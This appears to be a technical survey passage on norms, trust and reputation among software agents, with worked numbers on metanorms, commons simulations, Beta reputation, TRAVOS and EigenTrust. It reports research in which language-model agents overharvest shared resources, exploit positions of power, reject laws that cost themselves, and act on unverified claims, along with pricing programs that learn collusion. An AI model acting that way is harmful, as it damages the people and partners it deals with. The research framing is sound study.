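Conventions like these last because an agent that departs from them does worse. But a provider that can sell a buyer's question for 10 gains by selling it, even if every other provider keeps its clients' secrets. Repeated dealings produce a norm against such an act only if agents are willing to punish it, and punishing usually leaves them worse off.

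In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated how norms emerge and change. Twenty agents each had four chances per generation to break a norm. An agent that broke it gained 3 points, and every other agent lost 1. Any agent that saw the breach could punish it, which took 9 points from the offender and 2 from the punisher. Agents differed in boldness (how much risk of being seen they would accept) and vengefulness (how often they punished a breach they saw). The most successful agents left more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random changes.

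A little vengefulness is enough to deter a breach. If each of the 19 other agents has a 50% chance of seeing it, they need to punish only about 4% of the breaches they see to cancel the offender's gain. But an agent that never punishes gets the same protection and keeps the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Such agents do better, so vengefulness declines until bold agents can break the norm safely. After 100 generations, a partial norm existed in only one of Axelrod's five runs. In two others, breaches were common and agents hardly ever punished them.

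Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents could also punish anyone who saw a breach and ignored it. As before, the punished agent lost 9 and the punisher lost 2. An agent therefore did better to punish a breach if it had more than a 22% chance (2/9) of being punished for ignoring it. With the metanorm, the norm held in all five runs.

This result is less secure than it looks, because other researchers who rebuilt the model got the opposite outcome when they ran it for longer or slightly changed its parameters. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that without the model's random changes, a population in which every agent followed the same strategy would keep it for ever, whether it was a good one or not. The results in *The evolution of metanorms* (Prietula and Conway, 2009) generally supported Axelrod's, but not his suggestion that the two kinds of punishment have to be linked.

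A metanorm also depends on witnesses. When a provider leaks a question by private e-mail, there are none to blame for ignoring the breach.

### Sharing a lake

Fishing from a shared lake combines both problems, because agents have to agree on a limit and then resist exceeding it. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated this situation in GovSim. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what the others caught and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, and the fishery collapses if fewer than five tons are left.

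When the stock is full at 100 tons, the five agents can each catch 10 tons indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons instead, only 40 remain and the stock recovers to 80. That agent keeps the extra 10 tons, while all five share the smaller stock.

Piatti and colleagues also used two equivalent scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full 12 months in eight of 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never did so. Among the better models, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not talk. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

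Survival lengthened by four months on average when agents received a one-sentence warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues connect the warning to the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but it also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped by sparing them the calculation.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test, mostly with three runs per model. DeepSeek-V3 survived every time. GPT-4o-mini exhausted the lake in the first month without the reminder and survived all 12 months with it. Four DeepSeek agents could persuade a single GPT-4o-mini agent to catch less, but with three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek agents, the fish stock collapsed before the first conversation. Nearly all the models succeeded when Curvo and colleagues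 presented the same mathematics as a story about housemates removing rubbish, so success in such tests depends on the story as well as the incentives.

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what happens when one agent has more power. Four agents drew money from a shared pool that doubled each round. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, and a "king" could also take everything that was left. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds in five runs of each combination.

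| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models could still fail GovSim despite their high scores among equals, because agents in Borah's game also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool. Taking three more dollars earns an agent 1 point but lowers its own share by 0.75, so it gains little immediately by taking more. More capable models are also not always more cooperative. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation.

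### Agents that vote on their own laws

GovSim's agents could agree on a limit in conversation, but nothing enforced it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents proposed laws as short computer programs. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the lake and showed the voters its effects. Laws that won a majority applied automatically in every later round. They could limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and any agent that ran out of savings had to leave.

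Rehm counted a run as a success if the community lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. With plenty of fish, the power to make laws raised the success rate across eight models from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could just support five agents, the rate was 5% with or without laws. When it could not support all five, laws raised the rate only from 0% to 2.5%.

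The agents often proposed laws that would have reduced demand in time, but rejected them. Catch limits passed 35% of the time. Of all proposals, 17% were to expel a member named in the preview, and only 1.6% of these passed. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one expulsion law to a vote. The law won 8% of votes when the preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis.

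Groups could also succeed without expelling anyone. When the community began with a reserve of 100 units, which the agents could distribute by law, the success rate in the poorest lake rose to 27.5%. All five agents stayed in 10 of the 11 successful runs. A group's ability to agree on good norms can thus depend on what its members would lose and on how the ballot describes that loss.

### Proposing, testing and dropping norms

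A program can also look for useful norms while a system is running, which is called norm synthesis. It watches for conflicts, proposes a rule that might have prevented them, measures whether results improve, and keeps or drops the rule accordingly.

Suppose buyers in the report marketplace dispute 12% of reports, and the records show that many disputes concern sources the buyer can't open. The program proposes that providers attach copies of their sources, and applies this norm to a random half of the providers. Out of 1,000 reports in each half, buyers dispute 70 with the norm and 120 without it. If a dispute costs the two sides 20 together, the norm saves an average of 1 per report, before counting the cost of attaching copies. The marketplace should keep the norm if attaching copies costs 0.60 per report, and drop it if that costs 1.50. With only 100 reports in each half, a fall from 12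 disputes to 7 could easily be due to chance.

IRON, one of the synthesis systems that Morris-Martin and colleagues list, creates rules for simulated road traffic. When cars collide, it proposes a rule that requires a car in that position to stop. It then checks whether cars that obey the rule avoid collisions and whether cars that disobey it collide. If disobedient cars are just as safe, the rule is unnecessary and IRON can drop it.

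Norms that emerge without a designer can go through similar tests. Haynes and colleagues propose that a system should detect new patterns of behaviour, evaluate them, and encourage useful ones or discourage harmful ones. It should also re-evaluate established norms, since they may stop being useful when agents or circumstances change.

The procedure can fail if it uses the wrong measure. A norm that charged buyers 30 for each complaint would also reduce disputes, but only because buyers with bad reports would not complain.

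### Stable norms that do harm

A norm can last even when everyone would be better off with another. Suppose format B improves, so that two agents using it each gain 1.5, while two using A still gain 1. If everyone uses A, an agent that switches alone gains nothing. Switching is better only if more than 40% of its partners already use B, because at 40% both formats give the same average gain (1.5 × 0.4 = 1 × 0.6).

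Punishment can protect a harmful norm too. Haynes and colleagues give the example of army officers, many of whom duelled illegally because their fellow officers expected them to defend their honour. Morris-Martin and colleagues mention extortion in places under Mafia control. Axelrod's metanorm would sustain these practices just as well, because it rewards agents for enforcing a rule whatever the rule is.

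Sellers may settle on collusion in the same way. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. If one program cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war, which made the cut unprofitable.

A program that measures only total gains may not detect such a norm. In the earlier second-price auction, provider A earned 6 and the buyer gained 64. If B and C adopted a norm of never bidding below 60, A would earn 40 and the buyer would gain 30, but the total would still be 70. To detect the harm, the marketplace would have to measure buyers' gains separately and compare prices with what the work costs.

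## Trust evaluations from an agent's own experience

A norm applies to every provider, and a buyer can offer them all the same contract. To choose among them, the buyer also needs to know which are likely to do good work. The most direct evidence is how well each did on the buyer's earlier jobs. There are several ways to turn this record into a trust evaluation.

### Marsh's formula

Stephen Marsh made an early attempt to express trust as a formula for software agents. In *Trust in distributed artificial intelligence* (1994), he argued that trust lets an agent accept the risk of dealing with a partner that may behave badly, when refusing to deal would bring no benefit. An agent that knows it is taking a risk can also prepare for bad behaviour and limit the damage.

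Marsh measured trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He left out +1 because he thought that blind trust, which weighs no evidence, was not trust. An agent first works out how far it trusts its partner in the situation at hand:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the partner

It then cooperates if the answer is above a threshold:

threshold = importance × risk / (partner's competence + general trust)

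Suppose a buyer puts the utility of a report at 0.6, its importance at 0.9, the risk at 0.3, the provider's competence at 0.8 and its general trust in the provider at 0.7. Situational trust is then 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.18, so the buyer goes ahead.

The formula has some odd properties. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out unless the estimate of competence also depends on it. Multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so an agent that distrusts its partner and expects to lose from the deal can end up with positive situational trust. Marsh recognised the problem with negative values but left much of it for later work.

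General trust comes from past dealings, which Marsh let agents summarise in different ways. An optimist uses the highest trust value it remembers, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the average. With a limited memory, the optimist's trust can drop sharply just because it has forgotten its best experience.

Later models became more elaborate, and Marsh complained in *And so, to Calculations* that people without a doctorate in mathematics could no longer understand them. But one of the most common models needs only a count of good and bad results.

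### Counting good and bad deliveries

Suppose each delivery from a provider is good with the same unknown probability *p*, and the buyer starts out treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of any particular sequence of *r* good and *s* bad deliveries is *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. After seeing such a sequence, the buyer should give each value of *p* a weight proportional to this expression, which produces a curve that statisticians call a Beta distribution. The average of *p* under these weights is the chance that the next delivery will be good:

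∫ *p*ʳ⁺¹(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p* / ∫ *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ d*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In effect, the buyer adds one imaginary good delivery and one imaginary bad one to the record. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes a rating system for online trade based on this formula. The table shows how the estimate depends on the amount of evidence.

| Good | Bad | Estimate | Range that contains *p* with 95% probability | Estimate after one more bad delivery |
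|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.79 |

A provider with 8 good deliveries out of 10 has nearly the same trust estimate as one with 80 out of 100, but the buyer knows far more about the second. Some models therefore include certainty as a separate number. Certainty should rise with the amount of evidence and, for a given amount, be lower when the results conflict.

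A risk-neutral buyer with a single job can choose a provider by its estimate alone and ignore how certain that estimate is. If the buyer expects to hire again, uncertainty about a provider can be a reason to try it, because the provider may turn out to be much better than estimated.

### Partial successes and old results

Many results are partly good and partly bad. Jøsang and Ismail let a buyer split one delivery between the two counts, so a report with three sound sections out of four could add 0.75 to the good count and 0.25 to the bad one. The two amounts need not add up to 1, so a buyer can give an expensive job more weight than a cheap one by adding larger amounts.

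The basic calculation also gives a delivery from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's. The Beta model assumes that a partner's probability of success never changes (ElSalamouny, 2009). Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption with a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the buyer multiplies both of its old counts by λ. The table shows the estimate for a provider that makes 25 good deliveries and then only bad ones.

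| Forgetting factor | After 25 good | After 5 bad ones | After 25 bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forgets nothing) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Forgetting helps the buyer notice a decline sooner, but it also discards useful evidence about providers that have not changed. With a factor of 0.9, the counts can never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect record of a thousand deliveries gives an estimate of only 0.92. With a factor of 0.5, the estimate for the same record is 0.75, which is what a buyer that forgets nothing would give a provider with 8 good deliveries out of 10.

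### What results reveal about effort

In the running example, the buyer knows that careful work is right 90% of the time and cheap work 50%, so it can use the results to infer how the provider has been working. A correct report is 1.8 times as likely from careful work as from cheap work (0.9 / 0.5), so it multiplies the odds of careful work by 1.8. A wrong report is only a fifth as likely (0.1 / 0.5), so it divides the odds by 5.

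If the buyer starts from even odds, five correct reports raise them to 1.8⁵, or about 18.9 to 1, a probability of 95%. One wrong report then cuts the odds to 3.8 to 1, or 79%, and the buyer needs three more correct reports to get back to 95%.

The starting probability matters too. If only one in ten providers in the marketplace works carefully, five correct reports from a provider raise the probability that it works carefully from 10% to just 68%.

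To predict the next result, the buyer averages the two success rates, weighted by these probabilities. With a 95% chance of careful work, the next report has an 88% chance of being correct. The Beta estimate after five correct reports is similar, at 86%. If the next report is wrong, the Beta estimate falls to 75% and the odds estimate to 82%. They differ because the odds estimate always stays between the two success rates it is given, while the Beta estimate can approach any value. A buyer that has those rates wrong would do better to use the Beta estimate, which relies only on counts of correct and wrong reports.

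Both methods assume that the provider will keep working as before, but it may not if the payment changes. A record earned while the provider was paid only for correct reports is little help in predicting what it will do under a flat fee.

### From an estimate to a decision

Whether a chance of 82% is good enough depends on the price and on what a wrong report would cost. Suppose the provider asks for a flat fee of 40, and the buyer would lose a further 100 by acting on a wrong report. If *q* is the chance that the report is correct, the buyer's expected gain from relying on it is

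100*q* − 100(1 − *q*) − 40 = 200*q* − 140

The buyer can pay another 15 to have the report checked perfectly and throw the report away if it is wrong. The buyer still owes the fee for a wrong report but avoids the further loss, so with checking it gains 100*q* − 55 on average. If the buyer refuses the deal, it gains nothing.

| Record, starting from even odds | Chance of careful work | Chance that the next report is correct | Gain from relying | Gain from checking | Best choice |
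|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 70% | 0 | 15 | Check |
| Five correct | 95% | 88% | 36 | 33 | Rely |
| Five correct, then one wrong | 79% | 82% | 23 | 27 | Check |
| Two wrong | 4% | 52% | −37 | −3 | Refuse |

The buyer should rely on the report if *q* is above 85%, check it if *q* is between 55% and 85%, and refuse if *q* is below 55%. If the possible loss were larger, *q* would have to be higher for the buyer to skip the check.

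The buyer can also ask for a deposit, which changes both the provider's behaviour and the buyer's exposure. If the provider forfeits 37.50 for a wrong report, it expects to earn 16.25 whether it works carefully or cheaply, so the deposit is just enough to make careful work worthwhile, as the result-based payment was in the earlier contract. The buyer then gains 43.75 on average, more than it would from a provider with five correct reports and no deposit.

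The drawbacks are that the provider needs the money in advance and must trust the buyer not to keep the deposit by calling a correct report wrong. An independent party would therefore have to hold the money and settle disputes.

### Combining trust with contracts and monitoring

Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built choices like these into a single procedure. Their buyer keeps one estimate of how likely each provider is to succeed overall, and separate estimates for high and low effort. For each provider, it works out the best deal it could offer under several arrangements:

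- pay a fixed amount and leave the effort to the provider;
- pay according to the result, without watching how the provider works;
- pay to watch the provider, and reward the effort directly;
- pay according to the result, but pay less, because good work will also help the provider win later jobs.

The buyer picks the provider and arrangement with the highest expected gain, or declines if that gain is below what it could get without a deal. Monitoring also teaches the buyer how each provider performs at each level of effort, and the procedure compares this benefit with the cost of monitoring.

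Burnett and colleagues simulated a market of 40 buyers and 500 providers, in which newcomers constantly replaced agents that left. Agents met in groups that broke up after five rounds. A buyer gained 12 from a success, lost 1 from a failure, and paid 2 to watch a provider.

| What the buyers could use | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| Overall estimate only | 1.8 |
| Payment by result, no monitoring | about 0 |
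| Payment by result, with monitoring available | rising to about 2.4 |
| Monitoring and reputational incentives | about 3.6 |

Buyers that paid by result without monitoring did worse than buyers that ignored effort. To set the right payment, a buyer must know how much the result improves with effort, and these buyers could not find this out. The contract calculations for the running example assumed that the buyer knew the 90% and 50% success rates. A real buyer would have to learn them, and trust evaluations are one way to do so.

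Most buyers watched their providers less as their records grew, but they never stopped entirely because new providers kept arriving. The figure of 3.6 reflects only the buyers' gains. Buyers who counted on reputational incentives also paid less, so part of the improvement may have come at the providers' expense. The procedure also relies on providers to reveal what their effort costs.

### Trust in each term of a contract

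A single trust score can't show, for example, that a provider writes accurate reports but always delivers them late. Ramchurn therefore designed CREDIT, a trust model that keeps a separate score for each term of a contract, such as price, quality or delivery date.

Ramchurn starts from the premise that agents seldom choose simply between keeping a contract and breaking it. A provider can deliver one day late or five, and leave out one source or ten. He represents this as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many moves instead of two. Each further step away from the agreed terms benefits the agent that takes it, but its partner loses more than the agent gains.

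CREDIT compares what the partner delivered with what the agent had reason to expect. Most of these expectations come from the contract, and others come from the norms of the institution where the agents meet. For example, if a marketplace norm requires confidentiality, a leak lowers the buyer's trust in the provider even though confidentiality wasn't in their contract.

For each term, the agent then judges how well labels such as "good", "average" and "bad" describe the partner. It might have a confidence of 0.6 that the provider's punctuality is good and 0.25 that it is average. The agent uses these values to derive the range of outcomes it should expect next time. It can also combine its own experience with what other agents report.

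The agent uses this range to decide which terms to accept. Suppose the buyer needs a report by day 10, and the provider's record suggests that it will deliver up to three days late. The buyer then refuses any delivery date after day 7. With a punctual provider, it could agree to day 10 and might get a lower price. Trust thus affects the terms of a deal as well as the choice of partner.

In simulated trading of network bandwidth, Ramchurn found that CREDIT protected agents from exploitation in the long run and did better than comparable models against partly reliable partners. One of those models never stopped making agreements with a partner that kept defecting.

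Some of the unreliable partners in these tests defected to a set degree, which suits a method that allows for the usual shortfall. A provider that notices the buyer's safety margin might treat a promise of day 7 as day 10 and deliver on day 13. The buyer would have to keep tightening its terms until no date was early enough. An honest provider that was late twice through bad luck would also face the stricter terms.

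### Auctions that weigh bids by trust

In the earlier auction, provider D won with a bid of 5 because it planned to do cheap work, and the buyer could not tell this from the bids. A trust evaluation supplies the missing information. The buyer can multiply the value of a correct report by each provider's chance of success, and subtract the bid:

| Provider | Bid | Estimated chance of success | Expected value minus bid |
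|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90% | 70 |
| B | 26 | 90% | 64 |
| C | 35 | 90% | 55 |
| D | 5 | 50% | 45 |

Provider A now wins. Under the equivalent of the second-price rule, the buyer pays 26, the highest price at which A would still have won. A still does best to bid its true cost.

The estimates become a new weak point. If the buyer underestimates A's chance of success at 80%, B wins and the work costs 6 more than necessary. A buyer that runs the auction can also deliberately report A's chance as 88%, which lowers A's payment to 24. And because the payment is a flat 26, A could win on its record, then spend less on the work and raise its profit from 6 to 21.

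The buyer can remove this temptation by waiting for the result and then paying A the value actually delivered minus 64, the score of the best rival. A receives 36 for a correct report and owes 64 for a wrong one. Careful work still earns it 6 on average, while cheap work would lose it 19. The rule also discourages false claims about quality. If D claimed a 90% success rate and won, it would receive 30 for a correct report and owe 70 for a wrong one, so it would lose 25 on average after its cost. But providers with limited liability can't owe 64 or 70, and few would want to risk such a loss for an expected profit of 6.

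Ramchurn developed a trust-based version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism for allocating tasks. In his simulations, it eventually reached the best possible expected value, while the standard mechanism, which ignores the chance of failure, reached 91% of that value. In two other settings, the trust-based mechanism reached only 94% to 97% and 84% to 86% of that value, so using trust information poorly can be worse than having none.

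### Newcomers

A provider without a record has trouble getting one. In the decision table above, the buyer gains 36 by relying on a provider with five correct reports, but only 15 by hiring a newcomer and checking its work. At a fee of 40, the buyer never hires the newcomer.

A newcomer could compete by lowering its fee to 19. Careful work costs 20, so a careful newcomer would lose 1 on its first job, while a careless one would make 14. An introductory discount therefore attracts only careless providers unless careful ones expect enough later work to make up for the loss.

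A large deposit better separates careful newcomers from providers that can only do cheap work. If a wrong report costs the provider slightly more than 70, a provider that can only do cheap work expects to lose money at a fee of 40 and stays away, while a careful newcomer still expects to earn about 13. The marketplace has to make sure that honest newcomers can raise the 70, perhaps by letting someone else stand as guarantor.

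If every provider is new, the market can stall. Burnett and colleagues describe systems in which agents consider deals too risky without evidence, so they don't make the deals that would provide it. Burnett and colleagues see contracts and monitoring partly as a way to get the first deals done.

### Honest on small deals, dishonest on a large one

Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

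Weighting results by value makes this harder. After 50 honest sales worth 10 each, the unweighted Beta estimate is 98%. If sales count in proportion to their value, with a sale worth 1,000 counting as 1, the same 50 sales add up to 0.5 and the estimate is 60%, which is a fairer guide to a deal worth 5,000.

A better-informed buyer would also ask what the record is worth to the provider. If good conduct will bring the provider 20 more jobs at a profit of 6 each, and one proven fraud would end them all, the provider has 120 to lose. It should resist a fraud that would bring in 50 but not one that would bring in 5,000. The buyer can divide a large job into stages and pay for each separately, so that the provider never stands to gain more than 120 by cheating. This works less well near the end of the relationship, when the provider has few future jobs to lose.

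The prospect of further dealings can make even selfish agents reliable. Ramchurn and colleagues describe simulations by Wu and Sun in which sellers learned to exploit partners that always cooperated. The partners then learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. In response, the sellers began to cooperate, because cooperating earned them more in the long run. A buyer of reports could not simply copy this strategy, because one careful report in ten is wrong by bad luck and the buyer would punish the provider for it.

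### Changed behaviour and model updates

Forgetting old results is a crude way to deal with change, because it discards evidence at the same rate whether or not the provider has changed. The buyer can instead include the probability of such a change when it calculates trust. Suppose there is a 5% chance between any two jobs that a careful provider switches to cheap work, or the reverse. Five correct reports then raise the probability that the next report will be careful to 86% instead of 95%, and no number of correct reports can raise it above 89%.

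A provider that runs on a language model can change suddenly. Its owner may switch to another model, or the company that supplies the model may alter it, as when Anthropic changed the default effort setting of Claude Code. The provider keeps its name, cryptographic key and record, although a different system now does the work. A newer model may be more accurate on average but worse at the buyer's particular task.

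If the provider announces a model update, the buyer can keep the old record but give it less weight. With a record of 80 good deliveries and 20 bad, it might keep a tenth of each count, leaving 8 and 2. The estimate falls only from 0.79 to 0.75, but it is much less certain, so the next few results will affect it more. The buyer must choose the weight by judging how similar the old and new models are, and it may have little evidence for that judgement.

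Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. One simple rule is to restart a provider's record after two wrong reports in a row. If the provider switches from careful to cheap work, the buyer will notice after six reports on average. The buyer will also wrongly discard a careful provider's record about once every 110 reports. It could detect changes sooner by mixing in test questions whose answers it already knows, as long as the provider can't tell them from real jobs. Neither method reliably catches a provider that sends only a few of its jobs to a cheaper model.

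### Language models as judges of trust

A buyer agent that runs on a language model may not weigh a record as these formulas recommend. Agents acted on unverified claims in tests by Chugh and colleagues and made hasty purchases in tests by Bansal and colleagues, which gives some grounds for concern. But these results are only indirect evidence, because the tests were not designed to measure how agents learn from a partner's past results.

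An owner can have ordinary code, rather than the model, keep the counts, update the estimate after each job, and block any deal that exceeds the limit for a provider with that record. Experiments by Xiao and colleagues support this division of work. When the model was weaker, checks in code held up better than rules in the prompt. The model would still have to judge whether each report was good, and the code would record a mistaken judgment as if it were a fact about the provider.

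## Reputation: trust built on other agents' reports

A buyer that has never hired a provider has no record of its own, but other buyers may have one. If ten of them have each hired the provider twice and 18 of the 20 reports were correct, the buyer can put all 20 results into the Beta estimate and get 0.86, compared with 0.50 for a provider with no recorded results.

Reports from other agents also change the provider's incentives. Suppose each of the ten buyers would bring it future business worth 5. After giving one buyer a wrong report, the provider loses 5 if only that buyer leaves, but may lose all 50 if that buyer tells the others.

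### Discounting a witness by its own record

Adding up everyone's results makes sense only if the provider treats all buyers alike and the witnesses tell the truth. But a provider may work harder for a large client, and a witness may praise a partner or criticize a rival unfairly. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a trust model for such cases.

An agent that uses TRAVOS starts with its own experience and asks other agents, called witnesses, only if that leaves it too uncertain. TRAVOS sorts witnesses' reports into five bands by the success rate they imply, such as 0.8 to 1. To judge a new report, the agent takes the past cases in which the same witness gave a report in the same band and the agent then dealt with the provider. From the outcomes, it calculates the probability that the success rate in those cases was within the band, which is the witness's accuracy, ρ.

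The agent then moves the report towards complete ignorance, in which every success rate is equally likely. Ignorance has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.29. If the report implies an average of *E* and a standard deviation of σ, TRAVOS replaces them with

0.5 + ρ(*E* − 0.5) and 0.29 + ρ(σ − 0.29)

and converts the result back into counts of good and bad deliveries. Suppose a witness says that 18 of a provider's 20 reports were correct. The table shows what this is worth to a buyer with no experience of the provider.

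| Good deliveries after similar praise from this witness | Accuracy ρ | Good and bad deliveries counted | Buyer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.50 |
| No earlier cases | 0.20 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 5.3 and 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.99 | 17.6 and 2.0 | 0.86 |

The method also limits the effect of exaggeration. If the witness in the third row claimed 18,000 good deliveries and 2,000 bad ones, the buyer would count only 13.5 good and 3.3 bad.

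Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses. They compared it with an extension of Jøsang and Ismail's system that ignores reports far from the average. When some or all of the witnesses lied, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as the other system, and it improved as the buyer learned which witnesses to believe. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than a buyer that rated every provider 0.5. When half lied and the buyer had only ten earlier dealings with each witness, using the reports was worse for a time than ignoring them.

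The liars in these tests lied about every provider, so they could be identified from their records. A witness that is truthful about fifty providers and lies only about its partner would keep a high accuracy score. TRAVOS also assumes a fixed success rate, as the basic Beta estimate does, an assumption Teacy and colleagues call unsafe in many cases.

### Combining sources and passing trust along

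*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines four sources into a single score: witness reports, the agent's own dealings, the roles of the two parties (a buyer might trust any provider that belongs to its own firm), and certified references, which the provider collects from former clients and presents itself. References save the buyer from searching for witnesses, but they deserve less weight because a provider will leave out the bad ones. If a buyer scores a provider 0.75 from its own dealings, 0.9 from witness reports and 1 from references, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.81.

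A buyer may not know any of the witnesses either. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina address this in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* by weighting each agent's opinion by that agent's own reputation. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, where some members answered requests with fake files.

Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with every other agent from its good ones, counts negative totals as zero, and divides its trust in proportion. Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, buy reports from one another:

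| Agent giving the rating | Good minus bad results | How it divides its trust |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y: 6, Z: 2 | Y 75%, Z 25% |
| Y | X: 4, Z: −2 | X 100% |
| Z | X: 3, Y: 3 | X 50%, Y 50% |

All three start with a reputation of one third. In each round, every agent passes its reputation on in these proportions. After one round, X has 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, Y has 0.42 and Z has 0.08. Further rounds bring the scores to 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12, where they stay. Z has the lowest score because only X trusts it, and X gives Z only a quarter of its trust.

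Suppose Y and Z belong to one owner and start rating only each other. X's reputation drops to zero in the first round, because neither passes it any trust. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues return a fixed share of all trust in each round to a few "pre-trusted" agents, such as the network's designers. If X is pre-trusted and the share is 20%, X keeps 0.20, but Y and Z still hold 0.42 and 0.38, because X continues to pass them trust for their earlier work. They fall to zero only if X has had no good results with either. This tiny network exaggerates the problem, since X has no honest agents to trust instead. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of members were colluding.

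EigenTrust assumes that an agent that delivers good files also gives honest ratings, but providers competing for the same buyers have a reason to deliver good files and rate dishonestly. The scores are also only relative, so a buyer can't tell whether the best-rated agent is good or merely better than the rest.

### Future business as something to lose

Suppose the buyer pays a flat fee of 25. Careful work earns the provider 5 per deal and cheap work earns it 20, so in a single deal it will do cheap work. If the two expect to trade again, the provider also has future profits to protect. Let δ be the value it puts on the next deal relative to the present one. A δ below 1 reflects both impatience and the chance that the next deal never happens.

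If buyers always saw cheap work and then stopped trading for good, one cheap job would bring in 20 and nothing more. Working carefully every time would be worth

5 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 20 when δ is 0.75 or more.

In fact, buyers see only whether the report is correct. If trade ends after any wrong report, a careful provider has a 90% chance of keeping the business each time, and its position is worth *V* = 5 / (1 − 0.9δ). Cheap work saves 15 but makes the loss of all later business, worth δ*V*, 40 percentage points more likely. The provider stays careful if

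0.4 × δ*V* ≥ 15, or δ*V* ≥ 37.5

The future business at stake must therefore be worth 37.5, the same as the smallest payment for a correct report that makes careful work worthwhile. For that, δ must be about 0.97 or more, so even a perfectly patient provider would need a better than 96% chance of a next deal after a correct report.

The rule also causes careful providers to lose their business after ten deals on average. The earlier rule of waiting for two wrong reports in a row is more lenient, but it requires a δ of about 0.997.

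A higher fee makes reputation more effective because the provider has more to lose. Under the rule that ends trade after one wrong report, δ must be at least 0.86 at a fee of 30 and 0.70 at a fee of 40. At a fee of 20, careful work earns nothing, so no amount of future trade makes careful work worthwhile. Buyers that bargain providers down to their costs therefore remove the providers' reason to protect their reputation.

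### Missing and false reports

Reputation also weakens when buyers don't report. Writing a report takes effort and mostly benefits others. A buyer that has found a good provider may prefer to keep quiet so that the provider stays available. If news of a wrong report reaches other buyers only half the time, and the provider otherwise keeps its business, the business at stake must be worth 75 and δ must be about 0.98.

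A false complaint from a rival harms a provider even if it did good work, so the provider gains less by taking care. False praise also weakens the incentive to take care, since it can cancel out a true complaint. The TRAVOS trust model can learn to discount reports from a regular liar, but not from a witness that appears once under a new name.

### Shedding a bad name

A provider that has lost its reputation can also return as a newcomer. If a new identity costs *c*, a wrong report costs the provider only *c*, because its future business starts again under the new name. By the same calculation as before, the threat of losing its reputation no longer deters the provider from wrong reports if *c* is less than about 37.5, which is one and a half times the fee for a job.

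A marketplace could charge an entry fee of that size, but a careful provider would have to pay it again after each unlucky report, losing an average of 3.75 of its 5 profit per deal. Buyers could instead make a new name expensive by giving newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record.

In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled a repeated game in which players meet at random, sometimes make mistakes, and can change names freely. A good deal of cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, and Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because players can't tell them from offenders who have changed names. Entry fees let players trust newcomers but keep out people with little to gain from joining. Friedman and Resnick also proposed free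 pseudonyms that nobody can replace. An intermediary would issue each person only one for a given marketplace, using encryption so that it couldn't link the name to the person.

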